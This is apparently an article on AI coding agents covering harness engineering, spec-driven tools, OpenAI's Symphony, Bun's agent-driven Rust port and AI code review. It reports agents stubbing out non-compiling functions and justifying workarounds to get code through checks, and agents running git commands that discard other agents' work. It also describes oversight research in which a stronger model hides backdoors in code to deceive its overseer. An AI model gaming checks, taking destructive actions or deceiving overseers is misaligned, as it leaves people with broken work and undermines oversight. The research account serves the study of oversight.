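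Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist" for it. Each session starts afresh, so if two engineers agree in a chat that every network request needs a time limit, the next agent won't know. A new employee wouldn't know either, but could learn it from colleagues over the following weeks. Connecting the agent to the chat helps only partly, because old messages don't show which decisions are still in force.

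In the interview, Lopopolo gave the example of a fault caused by a network call with no time limit. He asks Codex to add the limit and to write in the reliability document that all network calls must have one. The team gradually records its unwritten standards this way. One interviewer worried that a rule written after a single failure would also apply to cases nobody had considered. Lopopolo's partial answer was that the prompts allow agents to object.

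### Automatic rules and regular cleaning

Agents don't reliably follow documents, so the team turned the most important rules into automatic checks. Each part of the product has the same six layers, from the definitions of its data to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. A linter, a program that checks code against rules, rejects code that breaks this structure. Its error messages explain how to fix the problem, so the agent gets the instruction when it needs it.

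The application has about 500 packages, which would be excessive for seven people working by hand. Lopopolo justifies the number by counting each engineer as ten to fifty people, because many agents have to work without interfering with each other. Within these boundaries, the agents have a lot of freedom. For instance, they must check the structure of any data that enters the program, but they can choose how.

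The code deteriorated because Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up. They then wrote down a set of principles, such as using shared functions instead of writing new ones for the same purpose. Agents now regularly search for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute.

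Lopopolo reports no error rates and says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. He also warns that other projects shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His team had the advantage of starting without old code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, recommends building such a harness to direct human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily to eliminate it.

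### "Let users export their data"

Deciding what a program should do is a good use of that effort. Suppose the owner of the bookmarking application asks an agent to "let users export their data". Almost any button that downloads a file would satisfy this request. The table shows a specification that includes the missing decisions and, for each line, a wrong program that the line rules out.

| Part | Specification | A wrong program it rules out |
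|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A signed-in user can download all her bookmarks as one CSV file (a table in plain text) with the title, address, tags and date of each. | It exports only the 50 bookmarks on the current page. |
| Behaviour | Every value in the file is identical to the stored one. | It writes the title "Bread, cheese and wine" without quotation marks, so the comma splits it across two columns. |
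| Limit | The file never contains another user's bookmarks, even if someone alters the request. | It takes the user's number from the web address, so anyone can change the number and download a stranger's bookmarks. |
| Limit | An account with 50,000 bookmarks exports within 30 seconds. | It looks up the tags for one bookmark at a time, which works for ten bookmarks but takes minutes for a large account. |
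| Exclusion | The file contains no passwords, login tokens or deleted bookmarks. | It takes "data" literally and copies everything stored about the user. |
| Exclusion | This change adds no import function and no other file formats. | It includes an import function that can overwrite existing bookmarks. |
| Test | Two users have three bookmarks each. The first user's file contains exactly her three. | It exports all six. |
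| Test | A standard CSV reader loads titles with commas, quotation marks, line breaks and Japanese characters, and all of them match the database. | It produces a file that looks right in a text editor but loads incorrectly. |
| Test | An account without bookmarks produces a file with only the column names. | It saves an error page as a CSV file. |

The specification doesn't mention any functions or libraries, so agents can rewrite the code later without making it wrong. It also omits the time limit on network calls, which applies to every feature and belongs in a shared document. But it has no test for the 30-second limit or the line about passwords, so an agent could violate both and still pass every check, as Carlini's agents could wherever their tests had a gap.

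### Tools that start with a specification

Several companies offer tools that have an agent draft such a document before it writes code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced a free one called Spec Kit. The user types "/specify" and a short description focused on what the program should do and why, and the agent expands it into a full specification. The user then types "/plan" with technical directions, and the agent writes a technical plan. The "/tasks" command has the agent break both documents into a list of tasks. According to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit*, the specification template covers examples of use, unusual cases, numbered requirements, measurable outcomes and assumptions. In the export example, one assumption might be that most users will open the file in a spreadsheet.

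Amazon's Kiro similarly produces three files, for requirements, design and tasks, and updates a feature's requirements when they change. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) classifies such methods by how closely the specification governs the code. In a "spec-first" project, the specification guides the initial work and may then go out of date. A "spec-anchored" project keeps the specification and the code consistent. With "spec-as-source", people edit only the specification, and agents generate the code from it. OpenAI's team is closest to the spec-anchored approach, since its agents maintain the documents and the code together.

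Public code suggests that most users of these tools don't get that far. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and collected more than 470,000 specification files from GitHub. In a sample of 266 popular, active projects, 81.5 percent of the files had only one recorded change, so nobody had revised them after they were added. This figure overstates the neglect, because some tools create a new file for every change.

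GitHub advises users to keep technical details out of the specification, but most don't. A language model classified 77.6 percent of 1,000 specifications as containing such details. Some of the people interviewed included them because the agent lacked information about the company's internal systems, or because they didn't trust it with a hard task. Three quarters of these specifications name functions, files, library versions or similar details, which may change even when the program's behaviour doesn't.

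Agarwal and colleagues use the time limit on a login session to explain how a specification and its program come to differ. If the specification sets a limit of 30 minutes and the agent implements 60, the agent has made a mistake. If the team later decides on 60 but doesn't update the specification, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can find the difference in both cases, but it can't determine which number is right. OpenAI's document-cleaning agent has the same problem. It changes documents that don't match the code, so it could rewrite a correct rule to fit a faulty program.

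Most of the practitioners found agents more reliable with a specification, though they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. One team reported on Reddit that working from a specification took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as much time as direct prompting, and that they "couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people may benefit mainly from working out what they want before they delegate. If so, the owner of the bookmarking application would gain from answering the questions in the table even if the agent never saw her answers. But many users have an agent write the specification and then read only parts of it, so they lose much of this benefit. If the same agent also writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in the specification, the code and the tests.

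### Symphony: an agent for every open task

By the end of 2025, the OpenAI engineers had found that most people could supervise three to five Codex sessions before they began to forget which was doing what. *Una especificación de código abierto para la orquestación de Codex* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, the harness that OpenAI built in response. Symphony monitors a task board in Linear, a project-management program, and gives every open task an agent with its own workspace. It restarts any agent that crashes or stalls.

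For a large job, an agent first writes a plan. Once a person approves it, the agent divides the job into tasks and records which ones have to wait for others. Agents can also add tasks for problems they notice while working. A file called WORKFLOW.md describes how to handle a task from start to finish. The engineers had followed this routine before but had never written it down. Product managers and designers can request a feature by describing it on the board, and receive a video of it working in the product.

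Some OpenAI teams merged six times as many pull requests after three weeks with Symphony, though that number doesn't measure how useful the changes were. Kotliarskyi and colleagues acknowledge that because the engineers no longer followed each session, they couldn't correct an agent as it worked, and some results missed the goal completely. When this happened, the team improved the tests, tools and documents so that the next agent would do better. Engineers still work directly with an agent on problems that are ambiguous or need expert judgement.

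OpenAI published Symphony mainly as a specification, SPEC.md, and invited programmers to have their own agents build it. The team had used agents to produce the specification. One agent wrote it from the existing private code, another built the program from it without seeing that code, and a third compared the two versions and corrected the specification. This process repeated until the agents could reproduce the system closely. As with SQLite, the working program came before its specification.

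### Is a complete specification a program?

Haskell programmer Gabriella Gonzalez uses SPEC.md as evidence against replacing coding with writing specifications in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). She argues that a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program must become code or English as rigid as code, so writing it takes as much precision as programming and saves no work.

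SPEC.md gives her good examples. It lists the program's data fields one by one and includes whole procedures that differ from code mainly in not belonging to a particular language. It also contains a formula for how long Symphony waits before it retries a failed task. For attempt number *k*, with the standard settings, the delay in milliseconds is

$$\min(10{,}000 \times 2^{\,k-1},\ 300{,}000)$$

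The delay starts at 10 seconds, doubles to 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then stays at five minutes. Someone who writes this formula has already programmed the delay.

Gonzalez also tried OpenAI's suggestion and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from the specification. The result had several bugs. After Claude fixed them, she tested Symphony by asking it to create an empty repository, but the agent ran without making any progress. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that Codex built working versions in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, but they don't say how they tested them. Both accounts could be accurate, since Gonzalez made a single attempt in a less common language, and OpenAI may have improved the specification in the weeks between her post and theirs.

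By her own count, SPEC.md is a sixth as long as OpenAI's version of the program in the language Elixir, so even a specification this detailed can be considerably shorter than the code. A specification also doesn't need to determine a single program. Very different programs could satisfy every line of the export specification, and the owner of the bookmarking application would accept most of them. She only has to rule out the unacceptable ones, which is often much less work than writing an acceptable program herself.

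### Filling the gaps from convention

The usual reply to Gonzalez is that agents use convention to fill in what a specification omits. Nobody has to tell an agent to start a CSV file with column names, because its training data includes many files that start this way. This is why the instruction "add search" often produces something usable.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how often three models correctly guessed requirements left out of their prompts. For 65 percent of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt led to the right behaviour. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed 44.7 percent of those left out. Current models are much stronger and probably guess more. However, different prompts led to different guesses, and a change of model was almost twice as likely to break an unstated requirement as a stated one.

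That instability matters when agents rewrite a program. The export specification lists four columns but doesn't fix their order. Any order is reasonable at first, but a user may write a script that reads the address from the second column. If an agent later rewrites the export and puts the tags in that column, the user's script stops working even though every test still passes.

Conventions can also conflict with the specification. Spreadsheets treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. Bookmark titles usually come from web pages, so a malicious site could choose a title that runs as a formula when the user opens her file in a spreadsheet. A common defence is to put an apostrophe in front of such titles, but this breaks the specification, which requires every value to be identical to the stored one. An agent that follows the specification exactly leaves the user exposed to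 the attack. The owner has to decide which matters more, but she may not know about the conflict.

An agent can't infer facts about a particular business from convention. If the owner has promised her users in an email that private bookmarks will never leave the server, an agent that can't see the email will export them, because "all her bookmarks" includes the private ones. Convention doesn't help with new kinds of products either, because none exists for them yet. Lopopolo also thinks that models still need people for work that is both hard and new.

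When an agent's mistake reveals a gap in the specification, OpenAI's team writes down a rule to fill it. The team never had a complete specification, and didn't need one as long as it could repair the mistakes easily. This approach works for a missing time limit, but not for a private bookmark in a file that a user has already downloaded and passed on, so the owner has to think of the rule about bookmarks before the agent starts.

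## Bun's port from Zig to Rust under one engineer

OpenAI's team found the gaps in its documents when agents made mistakes. When a working program already exists, agents can find most of what they need to know in its code. Jarred Sumner relied on this in May 2026, when he had agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and many other tools. It has over 22 million downloads a month.

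*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days as the only engineer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5. Claude Code also runs on Bun. Anthropic therefore benefits if the port looks like a success, and most of the figures come from Sumner himself.

Many of the bugs he wanted to eliminate involved memory. JavaScript frees memory automatically, whereas a Zig programmer has to free each piece exactly once. Bun mixes the two, and its programmers sometimes forgot to free memory, freed it twice or freed it while it was still in use. Rust frees memory automatically when a value goes out of use, and its compiler rejects most of these mistakes, except in code the programmer marks "unsafe". OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* adds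 that the Bun project disagreed with Zig's developers about AI-written code.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, so he would never have attempted it that way. He didn't expect the agents to succeed. On 5 May he suggested that the new code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, but he merged it nine days later.

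### Rules for the translation

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the architecture, so that the new code would resemble the old line by line. He put off turning it into more typical Rust.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a file called PORTING.md. A second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which wasn't explicit in the Zig code. Agents traced every field of every data structure through the code and proposed a lifetime for it, which two reviewers tried to refute. Further reviewers looked for contradictions between the two files, and Sumner read both himself.

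He then tried the rules on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers compared it with the original and the rules, and a fourth agent applied their corrections. Similar groups of four did most of the later work.

The groups ran in Claude Code's dynamic workflows, in which Claude Code writes a JavaScript program that defines and coordinates the agents (Willison, 2026). The order of the steps was therefore largely fixed in code, unlike in Cursor's system, where planners kept deciding what to do next. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the workflow rather than correct the code by hand.

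One such mistake appeared two minutes after he started the agents on all 1,448 files. The agents shared a working copy, and one of them ran a git command that sets aside every uncommitted change, including the other agents' work. Another ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. Giving each agent its own copy, as Osmani advises, would have filled the disk. Sumner instead told the agents to use git only to commit specific files, and not to compile anything, because compiling was slow. He then spread them over four working copies.

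At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The commit log shows nearly 800,000 added lines by the end of the first day, though none of the code worked yet.

The reviewers had separate context windows, didn't see the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the writer had passed a pipe (a channel between two programs) to a C library, which would close it a moment later. Rust would already have freed the memory by then, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Sumner wanted Rust's automatic freeing to prevent this kind of bug, but here it had caused one. The code compiled without errors, but the reviewer found the bug before the merge.

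### Compiler errors and tests as a list of tasks

The Zig compiler had compiled Bun as a single unit. Sumner wanted about 100 separate Rust packages, which compile faster, but Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between packages. One workflow determined where to move the code that caused them, and another moved it. This revealed about 16,000 compiler errors.

For each package, the workflow ran the compiler once, sorted the errors by file and divided them among the agents. The errors served as a list of tasks, much as failing tests had for Carlini's agents. But when told to make the packages compile, the agents replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem disappeared within hours.

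Once Bun compiled, the agents got it to start, then repaired its commands one by one, then worked through its tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the Rust version without a rewrite. Some write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited the memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

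The last step was to run the tests on Bun's build servers for Linux, macOS and Windows. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. When every test passed on all platforms, Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried some commands himself and merged the code. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks.

### How the figures fit together

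Sumner gives several counts that measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 64 agents | The most at work at one time, 16 in each of four working copies |
| About 50 workflows | All those used over the 11 days, with four running at once at the peak |
| 535,496 lines | The old Zig code without comments |
| 1,009,272 lines | The lines that the merged change added |
| About 780,000 lines | The Rust code in July |
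| 6,502 commits | The agents' work without merges (6,778 with them) |

Since the 64 agents worked in groups of four, only 16 could be writing first versions or repairs at any moment, and half of the agents were reviewers. Sumner doesn't explain the gap between a million added lines and 780,000 lines of Rust, though comments and later cleanup may account for it. An outside analysis of the project's history, *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, found 6,755 commits, including 276 merges, which is close to Sumner's total.

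At Anthropic's public prices, the work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000, or 16 cents per added line, compared with 20 cents for Carlini's compiler. The agents read about 78 billion tokens, 92 percent of them cached, and wrote 690 million. They wrote roughly half as many tokens per line as Carlini's agents did, perhaps because they had less to work out for themselves. The $165,000 excludes Sumner's time, and Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that it doesn't seem to include the build servers either.

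### The old program as the specification

A port suits agents unusually well because the old program and its tests almost completely determine what the new one should do. Bun's agents had both the code and the tests. Carlini's agents had tests but not the source code of an existing compiler, and Cursor's had SQLite's manual but neither its tests nor its code. If the owner of the bookmarking application had wanted to port an existing export function, an agent could have read the column order from the old code.

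The old program also made the work easy to divide. Each Zig file became a Rust file, and most design decisions already existed, so the conflicting decisions that Yan warns about were less likely. Reviewers could compare each new file with its original instead of guessing what its author intended.

Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Such a move depends on tests that are as thorough as Bun's and work in any language. Anthropic has repeated the method under such conditions, and reports in a migration guide that individual developers there ported ten packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

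An outsider who ports a program also has to keep up with changes to the original. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the download tool curl, examined agents' attempts to translate it into Rust. In the roughly three weeks this took, curl's developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and none of the fixes reached the translations. Sumner, by contrast, controlled both versions of Bun and could abandon the old one.

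### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust version. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Bun's Zig code, this line registered a file for automatic reloading and checked the result. The agents translated it into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from the version that users receive. That version never registered the file, so automatic reloading broke in some projects. Tests on the debug version couldn't have caught the bug because that version worked. The Rust line would have looked like an exact translation to a reviewer comparing the two.

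Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached that limit. Reaching it also triggered an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, a write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program instead of letting it overwrite other memory. An agent that ports a program faithfully will also reproduce its faults, unless someone has written a test for them.

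Techzine reports complaints that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out changes. At least one existing test no longer fitted, because it expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version needed less memory for such files and read it successfully.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence of security. *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), a digest of changes to the code, lists repairs to 36 security issues in the week of the merge. It's unclear how many the port introduced. A few days after the merge, the team added Miri, a tool that runs Rust code to detect memory errors the compiler misses. According to *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), the same change repaired a serious fault in how one of Bun's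 data structures accessed memory.

Such faults are possible because about 27,000 lines of the new code are in "unsafe" passages. Sumner expects this number to fall, but it can't reach zero because Bun relies on C and C++ libraries. The team has since completed 11 rounds of security review with another Anthropic product, Claude Code Security, though Sumner doesn't report the findings. The team also runs automatically generated inputs through Bun's parsers continuously. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

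### Release and reactions

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner reports that startup became 10 percent faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports the claim that the new version was already in wide use. Prisma, a company that had struggled with memory leaks and a connection fault in the old version, says the new one passed the same tests.

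Sumner had announced the first stable release for 7 July, but it came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the dates Sumner missed and describes the frustration of users like himself. By then Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests, and its main bot had made 15,800 commits in a month. Lockwood had seen the bot's open pull requests rise from 1,277 to 2,475 in less than three weeks of July.

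The release also contained many new features, so the delay can't be attributed to the quality of the port alone. But the 11 days cover only the time it took to pass the tests. At that point, Sumner was confident enough to commit to the new code, but not to release it.

The release notes, *Bun 1.4* by jarred, ciro and colleagues (2026), report more than 2,900 fixed issues, lower memory use and faster starts. They attribute part of the improvement to changes in how Bun allocates and reclaims memory, so the benefit of Rust itself is hard to isolate. In one of Sumner's tests from July, the old version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory after 2,000 builds of the same project in one process, and the new one used 0.6. He says the team had tried a similar repair in Zig but didn't trust it enough to merge it.

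In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), blames Bun's bugs on mediocre engineering, recalling that Sumner used to take on problems he was "not yet equipped to solve". Sumner says that other Zig users don't have Bun's bugs, but he attributes them to its unusual mixture of automatic and manual memory management. Nobody has tested how much the same agents could have improved the Zig code for $165,000.

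Two weeks after the stable release, jarred (2026) announced fixes for another 202 issues in *Bun v1.4.1*. That version also introduced a bug that stopped some programs built with the web framework Elysia from loading, and Bun fixed it in version 1.4.2. Such totals also cover older problems and new features, so they don't show how many bugs came from the port.

### Amazon's AWS emulator

Amazon used agents to build a new product rather than port an old one. Its AWS emulator, which Willison described in November 2026, imitates many of Amazon's cloud services on a local computer, so programmers can test software without paying for the real services. A large swarm of agents wrote the emulator in Rust and made 29,684 commits in the first three weeks, or about 1,400 a day, more than twice the average rate of Bun's port.

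Users can already run the emulator, though on macOS and Windows it needs Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Although the product is new, it has to reproduce the behaviour of existing services. Amazon's agents could therefore get the correct response to a request from the real services, much as GCC helped Carlini's agents find mistakes in their compiler.

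## Using a second model to review or advise

Amazon's agents could compare the emulator's responses with those of the real services. Most new programs have no original to compare with, and tests check only what someone thought of testing. Many teams therefore have a second model judge the first one's work, and they do this in three ways.

In one arrangement, a stronger model reviews a weaker model's finished work. For example, a cheap model writes the search function for the bookmarking application, and an expensive one reads it and reports faults. The review adds little to the cost because reading a change usually takes far fewer tokens than producing it. But by the time the reviewer finds a bad design decision, the cheap model may have built the whole feature on it.

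A weaker model can instead ask a stronger one for advice while it works, for example about how to organise the search before it writes any code. Advice this early can still change the design, but only if the weaker model recognises that it needs help.

Two equally capable models, often copies of the same model, can also check each other. One has spent hours writing the code, and the other sees only the result. Since they are equally capable, any benefit has to come from this difference in context.

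In 2024, before most of the systems described so far, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review similar code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone. Judging a reviewer therefore requires measuring both the share of faulty work it catches and the share of sound work it wrongly rejects.

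### Cognition's reviewer

Cognition has a separate agent, Devin Review, examine the changes that Devin makes. According to Yan, it finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin had treated as finished, and about 58 percent of them are severe (including logic errors, unhandled edge cases and security holes). Devin now fixes the bugs and submits the code for another review, so most are fixed before a person opens the pull request.

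Yan doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms or how many bugs it misses, so his account isn't enough to judge it. Finding two bugs per change could mean that the reviewer is good at catching bugs or that the code contains many. He also says the reviewer often finds new bugs in each further round. It may have missed them earlier, Devin's fixes may have introduced them, or a model told to look for faults may keep reporting them whether or not they are real.

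Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it started without the writer's context. Yan attributes this mainly to context rot, because after hours of work the writer's context is full of files, commands and abandoned approaches. The reviewer starts with only the diff, the list of changed lines, and looks up whatever else it needs.

The reviewer also doesn't see the specification, so it has to infer the purpose of the code from the code itself. Yan considers this an advantage because the reviewer can question an instruction that the writer simply followed. For example, if a user tells Devin to store passwords insecurely, Devin may comply, and a reviewer that never saw the instruction will report a security hole.

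But such a reviewer also objects to things the user had good reasons to want. Devin therefore filters the reviewer's findings, using what it knows about the user's instructions and earlier decisions. This keeps the two agents from repeating the same arguments, overriding the user or repairing code unrelated to the task. However, the agent that made a mistake also decides whether to accept the criticism. Yan says models make these decisions reasonably with some dedicated prompting, but he gives no figures for this either.

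Independent measurements of AI code review are less encouraging. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether eight leading models could find the issues that people had flagged in 350 pull requests from open-source projects. When the models saw only the diff, they found between 15 and 31 percent of those issues. Another model decided whether a finding matched a person's comment, and Kumar validated this method at a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

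All eight models did worse when they also received the contents of the changed files, and worse still with further context from the rest of the program. This agrees with Cognition's finding that a reviewer needs little context, although Kumar added source code rather than a record of the writer's work.

Kumar's percentages probably understate what the models can do, because a model got no credit for finding a real bug that the human reviewers had missed. They also can't be compared directly with Cognition's two bugs per change, because Devin Review could find two bugs in every change and still miss most of what a person would flag.

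### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose agents produce 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty. A reviewer catches 70 percent of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. It therefore stops 140 faulty changes and accepts 60, and it rejects 80 sound changes and accepts 720. Of the 780 changes it accepts, 7.7 percent are faulty.

If *f* is the share of all changes that are faulty, *m* the share of faulty changes that the reviewer lets through, and *a* the share of sound changes that it accepts, then

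$$\text{faulty share of accepted work} = \frac{f\,m}{f\,m + (1-f)\,a}$$

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates examines the 780 accepted changes. If its mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, it accepts 30 percent of the 60 faulty changes (18) and 90 percent of the 720 sound ones (648), so the faulty share of accepted changes falls from 7.7 percent to 2.7 percent. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first reviewer, it accepts all 780 changes, and the faulty share stays at 7.7 percent.

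Real reviewers will usually fall between these extremes. The fourth line of the table assumes the second reviewer catches only 30 percent of the faults the first one missed, while its false alarms remain independent.

| Review | Faulty changes accepted | Sound changes accepted | Faulty share of accepted work | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0 |
| One reviewer | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 80 |
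| Two, independent | 18 | 648 | 2.7% | 152 |
| Two, partly alike | 42 | 648 | 6.1% | 152 |
| Two, same mistakes | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 80 |

With each added reviewer, a larger share of rejections are false alarms. About 36 percent of the first reviewer's rejections are false alarms. For an independent second reviewer, the share is 63 percent, because the first has already removed most of the faulty changes. If the two reviewers are partly alike, the second raises four false alarms for every fault it catches. A person or an agent has to deal with each false alarm, and an agent may damage correct code by trying to fix it.

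The example also assumes an optimistically high catch rate for the reviewer. If the reviewer caught only 31 percent of faulty changes, the best rate in Kumar's test, and still rejected 10 percent of sound ones, 16 percent of the accepted changes would be faulty, compared with 20 percent without review. At Kumar's lowest rate, 15 percent, the figure would be 19 percent. These are rough estimates because Kumar's rates are for individual issues, not whole changes.

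Improving the writer can help as much as adding a reviewer. If only 100 of the 1,000 changes were faulty to begin with, the single reviewer would bring the faulty share down to 3.6 percent. This is close to the result with two independent reviewers in the example, with about half as many false alarms.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is useful mainly if it catches faults the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the collection with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Chance would give 33 percent, because each question had three wrong options. In the other collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the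 rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, which suggests choosing a reviewer from another company. But accurate models also made similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. A team that buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore find that the two share more mistakes than it expected.

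Some models then graded the others without an answer key. A judge without a key compares each answer with its own, so it accepts wrong answers when it has made the same mistake and rejects right answers when its own is wrong. As a result, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. When a strong model reviews a weak one, the main danger is therefore that it approves mistakes they share. A weak reviewer may also reject a strong model's good work.

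Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the same problem with a measure that accounts for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent. An older measure called error consistency subtracts this expected match from the observed one:

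$$k = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose the results match on 91 percent of questions. Then *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between independence and making mistakes on exactly the same questions. Even at this moderate-looking score, both models are wrong on 5.5 percent of questions, more than five times the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent. CAPA, the measure Goel and colleagues developed, also takes into account whether the wrong answers are the same and how much probability each model gave to every option.

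Panickssery and others found that models acting as judges favour their own output, so a common precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough by having nine judges grade the free-text answers of 39 models. Models that were more similar to the judge tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve higher scores. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

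One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, greatly overestimated two models and ranked them in the wrong order. It rated the answers of a much smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and those of Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this trend has continued, second models are becoming more capable reviewers, but they also miss more of the same things as the models they review.

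These experiments don't establish how well current models review code. The models are from 2024 or earlier, the similarity measurements come from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues measured the judges' bias as a correlation without establishing its cause. Besides comparing an answer with its own, a code reviewer can trace what a line does or run the program, and checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one.

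Models still share mistakes in more recent tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in 2026, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Models that made the same mistake sometimes outvoted the best one. If 15 models had each been right 80 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their vote would have been right more than 99 percent of the time.

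On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a vote couldn't identify which one. Checking the answers against the text of the law could, and for software a test or a working program can serve the same purpose. This is a reason to have a reviewer support its objections with evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail, rather than settle disagreements by vote.

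Yan plays down the risk of having a model review its own code. He argues that agents have no egos and that any shared bias must come from training, which he assumes is now of high quality. But training is a likely source of the shared mistakes that Kim, Goel and their colleagues measured. A clean context removes mistakes caused by a long, cluttered session, which may be common enough to explain the two bugs per change, but it can't remove misconceptions that both copies learned in training. Cognition could separate these two sources of error by giving the same changes to a copy of the writer and to an equally strong model from another company, then counting the confirmed bugs each finds. Yan reports no such comparison.

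Cursor varied both the context and the training of its reviewers when its agents rebuilt SQLite. Lin gave some reviewers the worker's full transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. He also used reviewers based on different models. None caught everything, but he writes that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers with different blind spots catch more together. He compares this to self-driving cars, which can be reliable without any perfect component.

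This extends the table's case of two independent reviewers to a larger number. Lin doesn't report what each reviewer found, so his impression that they contributed a lot is untested. He also doesn't explain what happens when they disagree. If any one of five independent reviewers could block a change, and each wrongly rejected 10 percent of sound changes, together they would block 41 percent of them.

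### When the writer is stronger than the reviewer

To save money, a team may have a cheap model review the work of an expensive one. AI safety researchers study a harder version of this, in which the stronger model tries to deceive its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent tries to outwit an overseer.

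The game closest to code review is called Backdoor Code. The opponent hides a fault in a short program. The opponent wins if the program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong result for an input the opponent chose, and doesn't arouse the overseer's suspicion. In the other games, players look for a hidden enemy among them, a judge decides which of two debaters is right, or a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

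Engels and colleagues rated each model as an overseer and as an opponent with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. If the overseer has rating *G* and the opponent *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

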